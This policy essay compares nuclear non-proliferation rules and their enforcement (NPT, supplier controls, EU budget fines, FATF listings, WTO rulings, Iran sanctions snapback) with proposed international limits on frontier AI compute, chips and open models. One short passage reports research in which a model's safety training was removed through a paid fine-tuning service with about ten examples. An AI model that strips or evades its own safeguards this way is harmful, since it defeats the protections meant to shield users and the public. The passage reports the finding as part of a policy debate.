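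Legal theorists distinguish between a liberty and a claim. A state has a liberty to do something when no rule forbids it, and a claim when others are obliged to help it or leave it alone. A member that meets its safeguards obligations seems to have a liberty to enrich uranium, but no claim that would oblige anyone to sell it centrifuges. Goodman reaches much the same conclusion. Pandey (2026), writing for the Indian think tank IDSA, describes Iran's position as unusual but perhaps not "entirely wrong".

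The UN Security Council can take such a liberty away. In 2006 it ordered Iran to suspend uranium enrichment. The United States and its European allies say the order came back into force in September 2025 along with UN sanctions, but Iran, Russia and China deny this. The dispute is now part of the bargaining over how to end the war between Iran and the United States. In early December 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, suggested that Iran could reopen the Strait of Hormuz if Washington accepted Iran's right to enrich for civilian purposes, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Guterres says Iran-US war can end if Hormuz reopens*.

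### How suppliers narrowed the right

A country that may lawfully enrich uranium still has to get the technology, and few countries can supply it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines call for "a policy of restraint" in selling it. Since 2011 a buyer has also had to meet a list of criteria, including NPT membership. The Carnegie Endowment described the list at the time as a compromise between suppliers that mainly wanted to keep the technology from spreading and others that also feared discrimination by the handful of countries that process nearly all commercial nuclear fuel.

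Goodman sees little evidence that such controls have infringed developing countries' rights, and notes that nuclear power has spread from six countries in 1968 to more than 30. But those figures count countries with reactors, which suppliers wanted to sell. They can't be used to tell whether the controls achieved their purpose of keeping countries from enriching uranium.

Suppliers have also tried to persuade countries to give up enrichment voluntarily. In 2004 President Bush proposed reliable supplies of reactor fuel for countries that renounced enrichment and reprocessing. Australia, Canada, South Africa, Jordan and Argentina were among those that refused, according to The New Atlantis, an American journal. Some were close US allies that had no wish for a bomb but still wanted to keep the option of enriching or reprocessing.

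The United States had more success with individual buyers. Under what it calls the "gold standard", a partner legally renounces enrichment and reprocessing in return for American nuclear cooperation. The UAE accepted this in 2009 and Taiwan in 2014, but Turkey turned down a similar request. The United States never required it of Japan or of the European countries that already had enrichment or reprocessing plants, and its 2026 agreement with Saudi Arabia does not rule out enrichment. Whether a country is held to the standard therefore depends on when it started enriching or reprocessing and how well it bargains, as well as on the danger it poses.

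Sokolski proposes that NPT members not help any more countries without nuclear weapons to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and that Saudi Arabia be held to whatever limits Washington demands of Iran. This would end special terms for Washington's friends. It would also preserve the advantage of countries that built their plants early, much as the NPT's 1967 cutoff preserved the advantage of countries that already had nuclear weapons.

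### Equal rights to AI in official texts

China made the broadest claim in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, writing that all countries should have "equal rights to develop and use AI", whatever their size, strength or social system. It also opposed technological monopolies and exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, an obvious reference to American chip controls.

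In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution on AI capacity-building that China had proposed and the United States supported. Member states called for helping developing countries with skills, infrastructure and access to technology. The resolution is not binding and covers only non-military AI.

The AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi produced a declaration in February on making AI resources affordable, so that all countries can "develop, adopt and deploy AI". The text does not mention a right to AI, and the governments described the accompanying charter on spreading the technology as "voluntary and non-binding". The published list has 89 endorsers, including the United States, China, Russia and Iran, although Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, a page on an Indian government portal, gives 91. The United States could more easily endorse a hope for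 wider access than a right that might oblige it to sell chips.

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The founders include China, Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan. Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, Venezuela and ten African countries also signed (The Next Web, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*). PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* reports that any sovereign state may join, and contrasts the body with an American approach centred on export controls.

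None of this amounts to an Article IV for AI. Countries are already free to develop AI, because no global treaty forbids it. Many want a right to receive chips, models and training, but no supplier has accepted a binding duty to provide them.

### Using AI, building it and training frontier models

"Develop and use" covers activities that need very different resources, and a limit on one may leave the others alone.

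| Activity | What it needs | What could restrict it | Nuclear parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI | Access to a foreign service, or a downloaded model and a server | Bans on foreign users, limits on open models | Treating cancer with imported equipment |
| Building AI for local needs | Some advanced chips, data and engineers, and often somebody else's open model | Chip controls, limits on open models | Running a power reactor |
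| Training a frontier model | Tens of thousands of linked chips | Compute thresholds, chip controls | Enriching uranium |

A government could support everyone's right to use AI and adapt it to local languages while denying that anyone has a right to train a model that might cause a catastrophe. This would resemble the American offer of reactors without enrichment. India's delegate drew a similar line between weapons and peaceful technology in 1967.

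Peaceful uses are harder to separate from dangerous ones in AI than in nuclear technology. A power reactor cannot enrich uranium, but a country that buys chips to build ordinary models can train a frontier model if it links enough of them together. Suppliers worried about frontier training therefore have a reason to restrict chips that most buyers want for other purposes.

### The ladder-kicking critique

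The economist Ha-Joon Chang argues in *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002) that rich countries developed using policies they now deny to poorer ones. Britain and the United States built up their industries behind high tariffs and only later urged free trade on other countries. American tariffs on manufactured goods still averaged about 44 per cent in 1913. Switzerland had no national patent law until 1888, which left its companies free to copy foreign inventions. Chang took the image of the ladder from Friedrich List, a nineteenth-century German economist who accused Britain of the same thing.

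Douglas Irwin, a historian of trade policy, objected that Chang had studied only countries that succeeded. Other countries may have had the same tariffs and stayed poor, and the United States may have grown rich despite its tariffs. If so, the tariffs that free-trade rules took away were less useful for development than Chang claimed.

The charge that an AI limit protects the leaders holds only if the leaders rose by the method they now restrict, followers need the same method to catch up, and the leaders keep using it themselves. The leading companies rose by training ever larger models, with no cap on their size. Followers probably need large training runs to reach the frontier, though they can get part of the way by adapting other people's models. Whether the leaders would keep training larger models depends on the agreement.

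Safety can justify denying poorer countries a means of development that rich countries used. Rich countries used leaded petrol and ozone-destroying chemicals for decades, but banning both everywhere still made sense once their harm was known. A dangerous AI model could hurt people in every country, whereas a tariff mostly hurts foreign exporters and domestic customers. Critics of AI limits can accept this and still ask why the leaders in AI should judge which models are dangerous.

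### Who could reach 10²⁶ operations

The American diffusion rule of 2025 set 10²⁶ training operations as the threshold for an advanced model. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers might achieve 40 per cent of that in a training run. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 32,000 chips working for three months. Renting the chips at two dollars an hour each would cost about $140 million, excluding staff, data and failed attempts.

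Many governments could afford such a run, but few have the machines for it within their borders. Germany's JUPITER supercomputer has about 24,000 comparable chips and could finish the run in four months if it did nothing else. Britain's Isambard-AI, with about 5,400, would need almost a year and a half. The United States and China can do it easily, and a few other countries with large commercial data centres could too.

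Most countries lack the computing power to come near a threshold of 10²⁶. Only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions, the data-centre clusters from which companies rent out computing power, and only 30 of those offered the graphics chips that AI needs. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) takes these figures from a 2024 survey by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who call countries with no such chips the "Compute Desert". China and the United States together had 49 regions with the chips, and all other countries combined had 52. The threshold would not block anything that a country in the Compute Desert could do in the near future.

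The effect on countries closer to the frontier depends on whether the leaders obey the limit too. Suppose a leader has trained a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations and a follower has reached 10²⁵, and that without a limit both would increase their training compute a hundredfold over several years.

| | Leader's largest model | Follower's largest model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ | 50 to 1 |
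| Later, no limit | 5 × 10²⁸ | 10²⁷ | 50 to 1 |
| Later, cap of 10²⁶ for everyone, existing models kept | 5 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 5 to 1 |
| Later, cap of 10²⁶ with the leader exempt | 5 × 10²⁸ | 10²⁶ | 500 to 1 |

A cap that binds everyone would narrow the gap in computing power, because followers could keep adding computing power until they reached the cap while the leader could not add more. Exempting the leader would make the gap ten times wider than it would be with no limit. The charge that limits protect the leader is therefore strong against an exemption but much weaker against a universal cap.

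Even a universal cap would preserve some advantages. No follower could overtake a leader that kept a larger model built before the cap, and the leader's companies would keep their customers and income. The countries with the most to lose would be those near the top that hope to move up, such as France, South Korea and the UAE. China would stay permanently behind the United States if American models were ahead when the cap took effect, but it would be safer from being overtaken by anyone else.

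### Limits on chips and open models

Chip controls affect a country long before it can train a frontier model. The diffusion rule's standard national quota was about 50,000 H100s. A country that used its entire quota for one training run could have completed 10²⁶ operations in 58 days, or ten times as many in 19 months, but its hospitals, universities and companies would have needed the same chips.

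Limits on open models could affect even countries with no advanced chips. Someone else has already paid to train these models, and smaller versions run on ordinary servers. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, therefore considers them one of the main ways for the Global South to gain its own AI capacity. Gomes argues that restricting them would make poorer countries more dependent on foreign cloud services and push users towards informal channels and suppliers that Western regulators cannot see.

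Gomes also doubts that such restrictions would prevent much misuse. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers used a company's paid service to undo a closed model's safety training, with as few as ten examples and for less than 20 cents. Their attack also worked on an open model. But a company can monitor its paid service and cut off a customer, whereas nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded.

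The evidence that restrictions displace the risk is mostly indirect, because no large restriction on open models has yet provided a direct test. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. The case shows that some buyers evade chip controls, but it is weak evidence about open models. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity managers, 69 per cent suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. Those employees were breaking company rules, so their behaviour doesn't reliably indicate what a country would do if it lost access to open models.

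Gomes accepts that access limits can reduce real risks when a model has extreme capabilities, but would prefer to build checks into the chips instead and have regional bodies under organisations such as the African Union verify compliance. Chips already in use would escape these checks for years. Gomes also warns that governments could abuse the controls to cut off rivals or suppress dissent, and wants several parties to approve any such action. Without that protection, the chip controls could give the leading states an even stronger means of selective enforcement.

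### Three defences of the limits

Supporters of compute caps answer that a high threshold restricts the richest developers first. This is true when the cap takes effect, but negotiators would have to lower the threshold as training became more efficient, and each reduction would bring it closer to the amount of compute smaller countries can afford. By the time the cap restricted those countries, the leaders might have earned years of income from models that newcomers could no longer lawfully build.

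A catastrophe would also hurt countries that had no part in causing it. An engineered disease would cross borders, and countries with weak health systems would probably suffer most. Weaker states have accepted restrictions for similar reasons before. According to Sokolski, during the 1967 negotiations over the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Burma's representative joined those of Sweden and Britain in arguing that the treaty should not guarantee access to nuclear fuel-making, because inspectors could not detect a switch to bomb-making in time.

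This argument supports limits on the countries most likely to build dangerous models, so it cannot justify exempting them. A government may also give more weight to a loss of growth that is sure to happen now than to a risk that experts cannot measure, particularly if it had no say in estimating the risk.

The remaining defence is that the leaders can compensate everyone else by sharing the benefits of AI. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty makes a similar promise about nuclear technology. Members undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge, taking into account the needs of developing areas. According to Goodman, the United States made clear during the negotiations that the promise would not override its export laws or compel anyone to supply anything.

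Some help did follow, as the IAEA's annual spending on technical assistance grew from $2.5 million in 1968 to $156 million in 2024. Goodman calculates that this is about 50 per cent more growth than rising prices, population and IAEA membership can explain. The money pays for useful work such as cancer treatment and pest control, but it is shared among roughly 150 countries. Each receives about $1 million on average, while a single power reactor costs several billion.

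Larger benefits have depended on politics. Matthew Fuhrmann found in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009) that governments used civilian nuclear deals to strengthen their allies and to court the enemies of their enemies. India's 2008 exemption fits this pattern. Nuclear assistance can also increase the risk of proliferation. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that countries receiving IAEA assistance related to the fuel cycle were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. These countries may have asked for the assistance because they already wanted a bomb, so it is hard to establish whether the assistance led them to pursue one.

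The Montreal Protocol is a better precedent for compensation. Its members set up a fund in 1990 to pay the agreed extra costs that developing countries face in replacing ozone-destroying chemicals. Rich and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund. A country giving up frontier AI would find its loss harder to calculate, since nobody knows what the models it did not build would have been worth.

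Shared AI would also have to be reliable. A supplier can cut off access to a model that runs on its own servers, as the June 2026 directive showed. Letting countries download the model would avoid this problem, but users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards, so suppliers would not want to share dangerous models that way. They could safely give away weaker models, chips for public hospitals or money. Weaker countries would have to trust the supplier to maintain their access to the most capable models.

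### Different interests in the Global South, and China's own

Developing countries differ in what they want from AI rules. The UAE and Malaysia host large data centres and want a steady supply of chips. India and Brazil also want models of their own. A country with unreliable electricity may care more about cheap access to someone else's models.

They also disagree about which diplomatic projects to support. Brazil, Indonesia and Kazakhstan endorsed the New Delhi declaration and joined the organisation in Shanghai. Pakistan and Venezuela joined the Shanghai organisation but were not among the declaration's 89 listed endorsers.

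Some developing countries want limits on AI. Many in Latin America and Africa, for example, want a treaty restricting autonomous weapons. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly voted 152 to 4 for a resolution on the dangers of these weapons. India voted against it, and China, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the UAE abstained. Objections to limits on AI therefore come partly from the developing countries with the most technology or military ambition, whose views do not represent those of the rest.

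China's position on equal rights clearly serves its interests. American controls limit the chips it can buy, so a norm against technological barriers would help it more than almost any other country. When Premier Li Qiang proposed the new organisation in 2025, he warned of an AI "monopoly" and urged developing countries to join China, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, an official promised the world open, high-performance models, according to the Shanghai government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026). Free models also win users for Chinese technology and weaken American companies that charge for theirs.

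Developing countries can benefit from an offer that China makes for its own reasons. A Chinese model they have downloaded works just as well whatever Beijing's motives. But their access to new models depends on Chinese companies and the Chinese government. Alibaba has released many open models, but in September 2025 it did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max, then its largest model.

China's sincerity would be easier to judge if Chinese models took the lead. A government committed to equal rights would keep sharing the best ones and would give the Shanghai organisation's other members a real say over the terms. China's record with nuclear technology gives some reason for doubt, since it has belonged since 2004 to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts other countries' access to enrichment technology.

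## Automatic triggers and political discretion in existing agreements

Much of the favouritism in the nuclear, lending and chip-control records arose where officials could choose whether to act. Negotiators can try to remove that choice with a rule-based trigger, under which a defined finding brings a set consequence unless somebody decides to stop it. Governments have written such triggers into rules on budgets, money laundering and trade, and into the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Some have caught rich countries and American allies, but the most powerful states have usually found a way around them.

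### Four steps from a measure to a penalty

A trigger starts with a measure, such as a budget deficit above 3 per cent of national income. Someone then has to find that a country has exceeded that limit. The finding leads to a consequence, such as a fine, and there is usually an override that can stop the consequence.

Discretion can return at any of these steps. Negotiators may leave the measure vague or choose one on which powerful states score well. Officials may delay a finding against a country they want to protect. The penalty may be trivial for a large economy, or nobody may enforce it. The governments that hold the override may use it to help an ally.

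| Rules | Measure | Finding | Consequence | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU budgets | Deficit above 3% of GDP and too little done to cut it | Ministers, on the European Commission's recommendation | Fine | A large majority of ministers rejects the fine |
| Money laundering | Number of poor ratings in a review | Foreign assessors give ratings, then members decide | Public listing | Members fail to agree on a listing |
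| World trade | Breach of a trade agreement | Expert panel, then an appeals body | Winner may retaliate | Every member, including the winner, objects |
| Iran deal | "Significant non-performance" | Any one state in the deal | Return of UN sanctions | Security Council resolution that no permanent member vetoes |

When diplomats call a penalty automatic, they usually mean that it is hard to override. Suppose five of ten governments want to fine a country and the other five oppose it. If the fine needs seven votes to pass, it fails. If it takes effect unless seven governments vote to reject it, it goes ahead. Reversing the voting rule in this way matters only if a proposed fine reaches the ten governments.

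### EU budget rules

The Stability and Growth Pact of 1997 commits EU governments to keeping deficits within 3 per cent of GDP. The European Commission, the EU's executive, monitors their budgets and recommends action, but national finance ministers originally had to approve each step towards a penalty.

Portugal exceeded the limit in 2001 and brought its deficit down under pressure, partly with one-off revenue. France and Germany also exceeded it. In November 2003 the Commission asked ministers to find that both countries had done too little and to order deeper cuts. Such an order was the last stage before penalties. Each country could vote on the other's case but not on its own. The proposals fell short of the required two-thirds majority, and ministers put both procedures on hold.

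In 2004 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the decision to put the procedures on hold. But it held that ministers had not broken the law merely by failing to reach a majority, so it could not make the missing finding itself. In 2005 the governments loosened the pact.

After the euro crisis, the EU made penalties harder to block. Under the 2011 reform, a fine that the Commission recommends against a euro country stands unless a weighted majority of ministers rejects it within ten days. Some lawyers doubted that ordinary EU legislation could change the voting method. *The Reverse Majority Voting under the ‘Six Pack’* examines whether the new method is compatible with the EU treaties.

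On 12 July 2016, EU finance ministers found that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action on their deficits. This finding obliged the Commission to propose a fine of up to 0.2 per cent of GDP, according to the European Commission's *Stability and Growth Pact* (2016). The maximum would have been about €360 million for Portugal and more than €2 billion for Spain. But the rules also let the Commission recommend cancelling a fine because of exceptional economic circumstances or a reasoned request from the country. It recommended fines of zero for both countries, and ministers agreed on 8 August, in Portugal's case through a decision titled "on imposing a fine".

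Spain received two more years to correct its deficit and Portugal one, according to Agence Europe's *Council cancels all financial penalties against Spain and Portugal*. The Local reported that the Commission feared provoking more hostility to the EU just after Britain had voted to leave. France and Italy argued for leniency, while Germany defended the rules.

Spain and Portugal were not among the EU's most powerful members, so their escape from fines is only weak evidence that the EU favours powerful states. France's treatment is stronger evidence. Its deficit had exceeded 3 per cent of GDP every year since 2008, but the EU extended its deadline in 2013 and again in 2015, so it never reached the stage of a fine. Spain and Portugal had received extensions too, but Commission president Jean-Claude Juncker answered "because it is France" when an interviewer asked him in 2016 why the Commission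 had given France leeway.

Reversing the vote moved much of the discretion from the ministers to the Commission. Seikel (2016) argues that the reforms strengthened the Commission's discretionary power. When the EU rewrote its budget rules in 2024, no country had paid a fine for an excessive deficit.

### Lists of countries with weak money-laundering controls

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a body of about 40 members that the G7 founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Assessors from other countries rate each country on 40 recommendations, which mostly concern its laws, and on 11 outcomes, which concern results. In the round of reviews that began in 2014, any of these scores could put a country on course for listing:

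- one of the two lowest ratings on 20 or more of the 40 recommendations
- one of the two lowest ratings on three or more of six key recommendations, such as making terrorist financing a crime
- one of the two lowest ratings on nine or more of the 11 outcomes, including at least two of the very lowest
- the lowest rating on six or more outcomes

The country usually had a year to fix its main failings before FATF's members decided whether to put it on the "grey list" of countries under closer monitoring. FATF attaches no penalty to the grey list, but banks and investors react to it. The IMF working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimated that a listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of its GDP.

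*Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) found that listed countries were quicker to adopt adequate laws against terrorist financing. The effect was stronger in countries more closely tied to international markets. This is good evidence that a list can produce compliance without a vote on sanctions, although a country can pass a law to satisfy FATF and then seldom use it.

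The numerical criteria have led FATF to list some well-connected countries, including Iceland in 2019, Turkey in 2021 and the UAE in 2022. Iceland and Turkey are NATO members, but FATF has never listed a G7 country. In 2016 the United States received the lowest rating for its rules on identifying the real owners of companies, a failing that lets criminals hide money in American shell companies. Its other ratings kept it well below the limit of 20. A simple count can therefore miss a single very harmful weakness in a large financial centre.

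Small states have complained about FATF's lists since the first one in 2000, which named 15 places. Many were small islands such as Nauru and Dominica, and none was a FATF member. Caribbean governments say that foreign banks close their local banks' accounts because of lists they have no vote on, while similar abuses go on in London and Delaware. Banks lose little by dropping a small island but can hardly avoid New York, so listing both would still hurt the island more.

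In October 2024 FATF changed which countries it would review most closely. It now gives priority to its own members, high-income countries and countries whose financial sectors hold more than $10 billion, twice the earlier threshold. It will leave out countries the UN lists as least developed unless members agree that they pose a significant risk, and it will give those it does review two years to improve. This exception follows public criteria, as does the Montreal Protocol's extra time for developing countries.

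Members can still use discretion for or against listing a country. They can nominate a country for review whatever its scores, as the United States and several European governments did with Pakistan in 2018. India's foreign minister later took credit for keeping Pakistan on the grey list. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, but in 2023 and 2024 its members did not agree to Ukraine's requests to list Russia.

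### Trade rulings without an appeals body

Before 1995, a government that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling, because every member had to agree to adopt it. The World Trade Organization (WTO) reversed this rule, so its members now adopt a ruling unless all of them object, and the winner has no reason to object. If the loser doesn't comply, the same rule applies to the winner's request to retaliate with trade restrictions.

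Powerful WTO members often complied with rulings against them. In December 2003 the United States lifted tariffs on steel after it lost a case and the European Union threatened to retaliate against more than $2 billion of American exports. The threat of retaliation was less useful to small countries that won cases. Antigua won a case against American restrictions on online gambling, and in 2007 arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year. Antigua has never done so, and the United States kept its restrictions. Brazil, which has a much larger market, won a case over American cotton subsidies and got the United States to pay Brazil's cotton industry hundreds of millions of dollars.

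American governments complained that the WTO's appeals body went beyond the treaty texts, treated its own past rulings as binding and missed its 90-day deadline. Some other members shared parts of this criticism. The body had seven judges, three of whom heard each case, and members had to appoint them unanimously. The United States blocked a reappointment in 2016 and every appointment from 2017. In December 2019 the number of judges fell to one, too few to hear an appeal.

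WTO members cannot adopt a ruling while an appeal is pending, so a losing government can now block a ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no judges. The United States did this in January 2023 after losing cases over its 2018 steel and aluminium tariffs. Weaker states have done it too, including Indonesia, which appealed in December 2022 after the EU won a case against Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore. The EU, China, Japan and dozens of other members agreed to use a substitute appeals procedure among themselves, but the United States did not join.

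### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

Under the 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work, and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions. Normally, Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions if Iran cheated. Resolution 2231 reversed the veto in these steps, set out in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015):

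1. A state in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes to be "significant non-performance".
2. The Council must vote within 30 days on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president has to.
3. If no such resolution passes, six earlier sanctions resolutions apply again after the thirtieth day.

A veto could therefore end the sanctions relief but not prevent the sanctions from returning. Galbraith (2015), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, calls this kind of clause a "trigger termination". A doubtful permanent member may accept stronger terms if it knows it can end them later.

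The rule for overriding the trigger was strict, but the standard for a breach and the process for finding one were loose. The UN Security Council had lifted sanctions only after the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken a list of specified steps. One government's belief that there had been a serious breach was enough to bring them back.

The trigger was also one-sided. When the United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, Iran could in principle have notified the Council of American non-performance, but this would have led to UN sanctions on Iran.

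The United States tried to use the trigger in August 2020, two years after leaving the agreement. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members wrote that it no longer had the right to use it, according to Security Council Report's *Status Update since our August Forecast* (2020), and the Council's president took no further action. The United States declared that the sanctions had returned, but nearly every other government treated them as still lifted. In this rare case, weaker states relied on their reading of the text to deny the strongest state a power it claimed.

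France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which had stayed in the deal, notified the Council on 28 August 2025. By then the IAEA had found that Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, against a limit of 3.67 per cent, and held nearly 50 times the permitted stock, according to the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025). On 19 September a resolution to keep the relief failed with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, so no permanent member had to veto it. A week later the Council rejected, by the same margin, a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deal's terms for six months. The 30 days ended on 27 September.

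Russia, China and Iran declared the whole process void, and Sedehi (2026), in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, sets out their arguments. They said that the three European governments had not completed the deal's own dispute procedure, which runs through a joint commission, foreign ministers and an advisory board. The Europeans replied that they had started the procedure in January 2020, but the commission never met to consider their complaint. The Europeans had earlier rejected Iran's excuse for its breaches, arguing that Iran had not completed the same procedure. Russia, China and Iran also argued that a party that breaks an agreement cannot claim rights under it, and that the Europeans had broken this one by failing to deliver the promised trade. The International Court of Justice has been cautious about such arguments.

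If the notification was void, resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and ended the sanctions permanently. Most Council members reject the view that it was void. But the trigger did not provide for a court to settle the dispute, so each government could act on its own reading.

Implementing the sanctions depended on a committee of all 15 Council members, which decides by consensus. By June 2026 it had no chair, and Russia and China had blocked changes to its list of sanctioned people and companies and rejected the candidates for its panel of experts, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026) reported that the dispute had also delayed the choice of chairs for the Council's other committees, a deadlock that had lasted a record eight months by August.

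On 17 September 2026 eleven members voted to extend the expert panel's mandate, but Russia and China vetoed the resolution. An American diplomat said the experts would have exposed prohibited cooperation between Iran and its partners, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). VOA, which publishes the American government's views, carried the government's allegations that Russia had bought Iranian missiles and supplied Iran with attack helicopters. If these are true, Russia was protecting itself as well as Iran.

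Britain insists that the UN sanctions on Iran remain "fully in force" and bind every UN member, according to *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026). Massoud (2026) reported in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* that the United States was seeking a new multinational body to monitor them by October. Western governments can enforce the sanctions themselves, but Sedehi expects many others to cite the legal dispute as a reason not to.

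### The case for discretion

Some discretion is necessary because a fixed rule can punish a country for a mistake or for bad luck. A fine on Spain in 2016 would have increased the deficit it was meant to reduce. When the Covid pandemic began in 2020, the EU suspended its normal budget limits, and kept them suspended until the end of 2023. Enforcing them would have forced governments to cut spending during an emergency. The suspension applied to all members at once, so it did not favour any of them.

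Governments also game fixed thresholds. Greece forecast a deficit of 3.7 per cent of GDP for 2009, but the figure was later revised to above 15 per cent. An AI developer could likewise stop a training run just below a compute threshold, or split it into parts that each stay below the threshold. Inspectors need some discretion to treat these as evasion.

A threat may also achieve more if the governments making it can withdraw it. In 2025 the three European governments offered to extend the sanctions relief if Iran restored cooperation with inspectors, dealt with its uranium stock and resumed serious negotiations. Iran did not do enough to satisfy them, but they could not have made the offer if the penalty had been fully automatic.

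These are good reasons to let officials delay or reduce a penalty, but not to let them do so in secret or on grounds the rule doesn't cover. WTO panels must explain their legal reasoning, and FATF publishes its criteria for sparing the poorest countries. The EU's power to cancel fines for "exceptional economic circumstances" is harder to check, because ministers can describe a political concern in economic terms.

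### Where powerful states escaped

Powerful states most often escaped enforcement before a finding against them became final. EU finance ministers failed to make a finding against France and Germany in 2003, and later deadline extensions spared France a finding that could have led to a fine. The United States blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body until no members remained to confirm findings against Washington, and FATF's members did not agree to list Russia. The second most common point of escape was after a finding, when penalties were ineffective or not carried out. Antigua had no way to retaliate that would hurt the United States, and Russia and China kept the UN Security Council's committee from carrying out the sanctions on Iran.

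No state in these cases escaped through a reversed vote, in which a measure takes effect unless members vote to stop it. WTO members have never all joined to reject a ruling, EU ministers have never voted down a fine the Commission proposed, and the resolution to keep Iran's sanctions relief failed. Reversing the vote therefore seems to work at the step it covers, but powerful states can shift their efforts to other steps. Stone's study of the IMF similarly found that favouritism was strongest where lending needed a decision to resume. Four sets of rules and a handful of disputes are too few to show how often this happens.

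The WTO is the best example for comparing the same institution before and after it adopted an automatic trigger. Under the old rules, the United States could quietly block a ruling it disliked. Under the new rules, it complied with many rulings, but to escape the rest it had to disable the appeals body in full view of the other members. It was able to do this because appointing judges required unanimous approval, a requirement that also kept experts off the Iran panel. A state expecting an adverse finding under an AI agreement could block the appointment of inspectors in the same way, unless the agreement let existing inspectors stay in office until their replacements arrived.

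## How draft AI agreements would treat strong and weak states

Researchers and campaigners have drafted several agreements that would limit frontier AI. The drafts specify who could block an inspection or avoid a penalty, so readers can check them for unequal treatment before anyone signs.

Two of the drafts would ban every member from training models with more than 10²⁴ operations, while letting people keep using existing models. That limit is a hundredth of the threshold in the American diffusion rule. The earlier draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's later draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would put the United States and China in charge.

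Two other proposals are outlines rather than treaty texts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests a Secure Chips Agreement, under which members would sell large numbers of the best chips only to countries that comply with an international AI agency's safeguards. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a worldwide "pause button" made up of export licences, production quotas and limits built into chips.

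In 2023 Trager and colleagues proposed an organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions instead of individual firms and data centres. Belfield compares it to the international bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering. Unlike the IAEA, which has the NPT, none of these bodies is backed by a treaty that denies dangerous technology to outsiders. The Secure Chips Agreement would add such a treaty for AI.

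### Who would rule, inspect and punish

| | MIRI draft | Book's draft | Secure Chips Agreement | Compute pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the rules | The United States and China, by consensus | All members, with a council of 15 | The AI agency and the chip-exporting countries | A council under the G7, OECD or UN |
| Whom inspectors check | Every member with a cluster larger than 16 H100 chips | The same | Large data centres and chip suppliers | Chip makers, cloud companies and large data centres |
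| Who finds a breach | The United States and China, by consensus | A majority of the council | Mainly the AI agency | National regulators, with international auditors |
| Who punishes | The two leaders together, or any member alone | A majority of the council, or any member alone | Chip-exporting countries | National regulators and export-control agencies |
| Possible exemptions | Approved projects, and lighter inspection of sensitive sites | Projects that two-thirds of the council approve, and adapted inspection of sensitive sites | Small purchases of chips | Larger quotas for trusted buyers |
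| What other countries get | Chips and existing AI | Chips, existing AI, a vote and a chance of a council seat | Chips and a share of AI's benefits | Possible help with inspection |

Unlike the NPT, the MIRI draft also binds the leading states, but its procedures favor them. Any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, and either can refuse. A Brazilian university with 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could reach the lower threshold in about a week. American and Chinese developers would need the same two approvals, but one of the inspectors would work for their own government.

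The coalition's technical body would also pass everything it learned to the American and Chinese governments, so the two leading AI powers could study other countries' training methods. Under the book's draft, the agency keeps declared runs confidential unless it finds a violation. A developer may go ahead with a proposed run if the agency does not respond within 30 days, but the agency can extend that deadline any number of times.

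MIRI defends the two-country council on the grounds that the two countries dominate AI and that the rules must be able to change quickly. The two countries would also pay for the regular budget, which the earlier draft split among all members, so other governments would save money but lose their vote.

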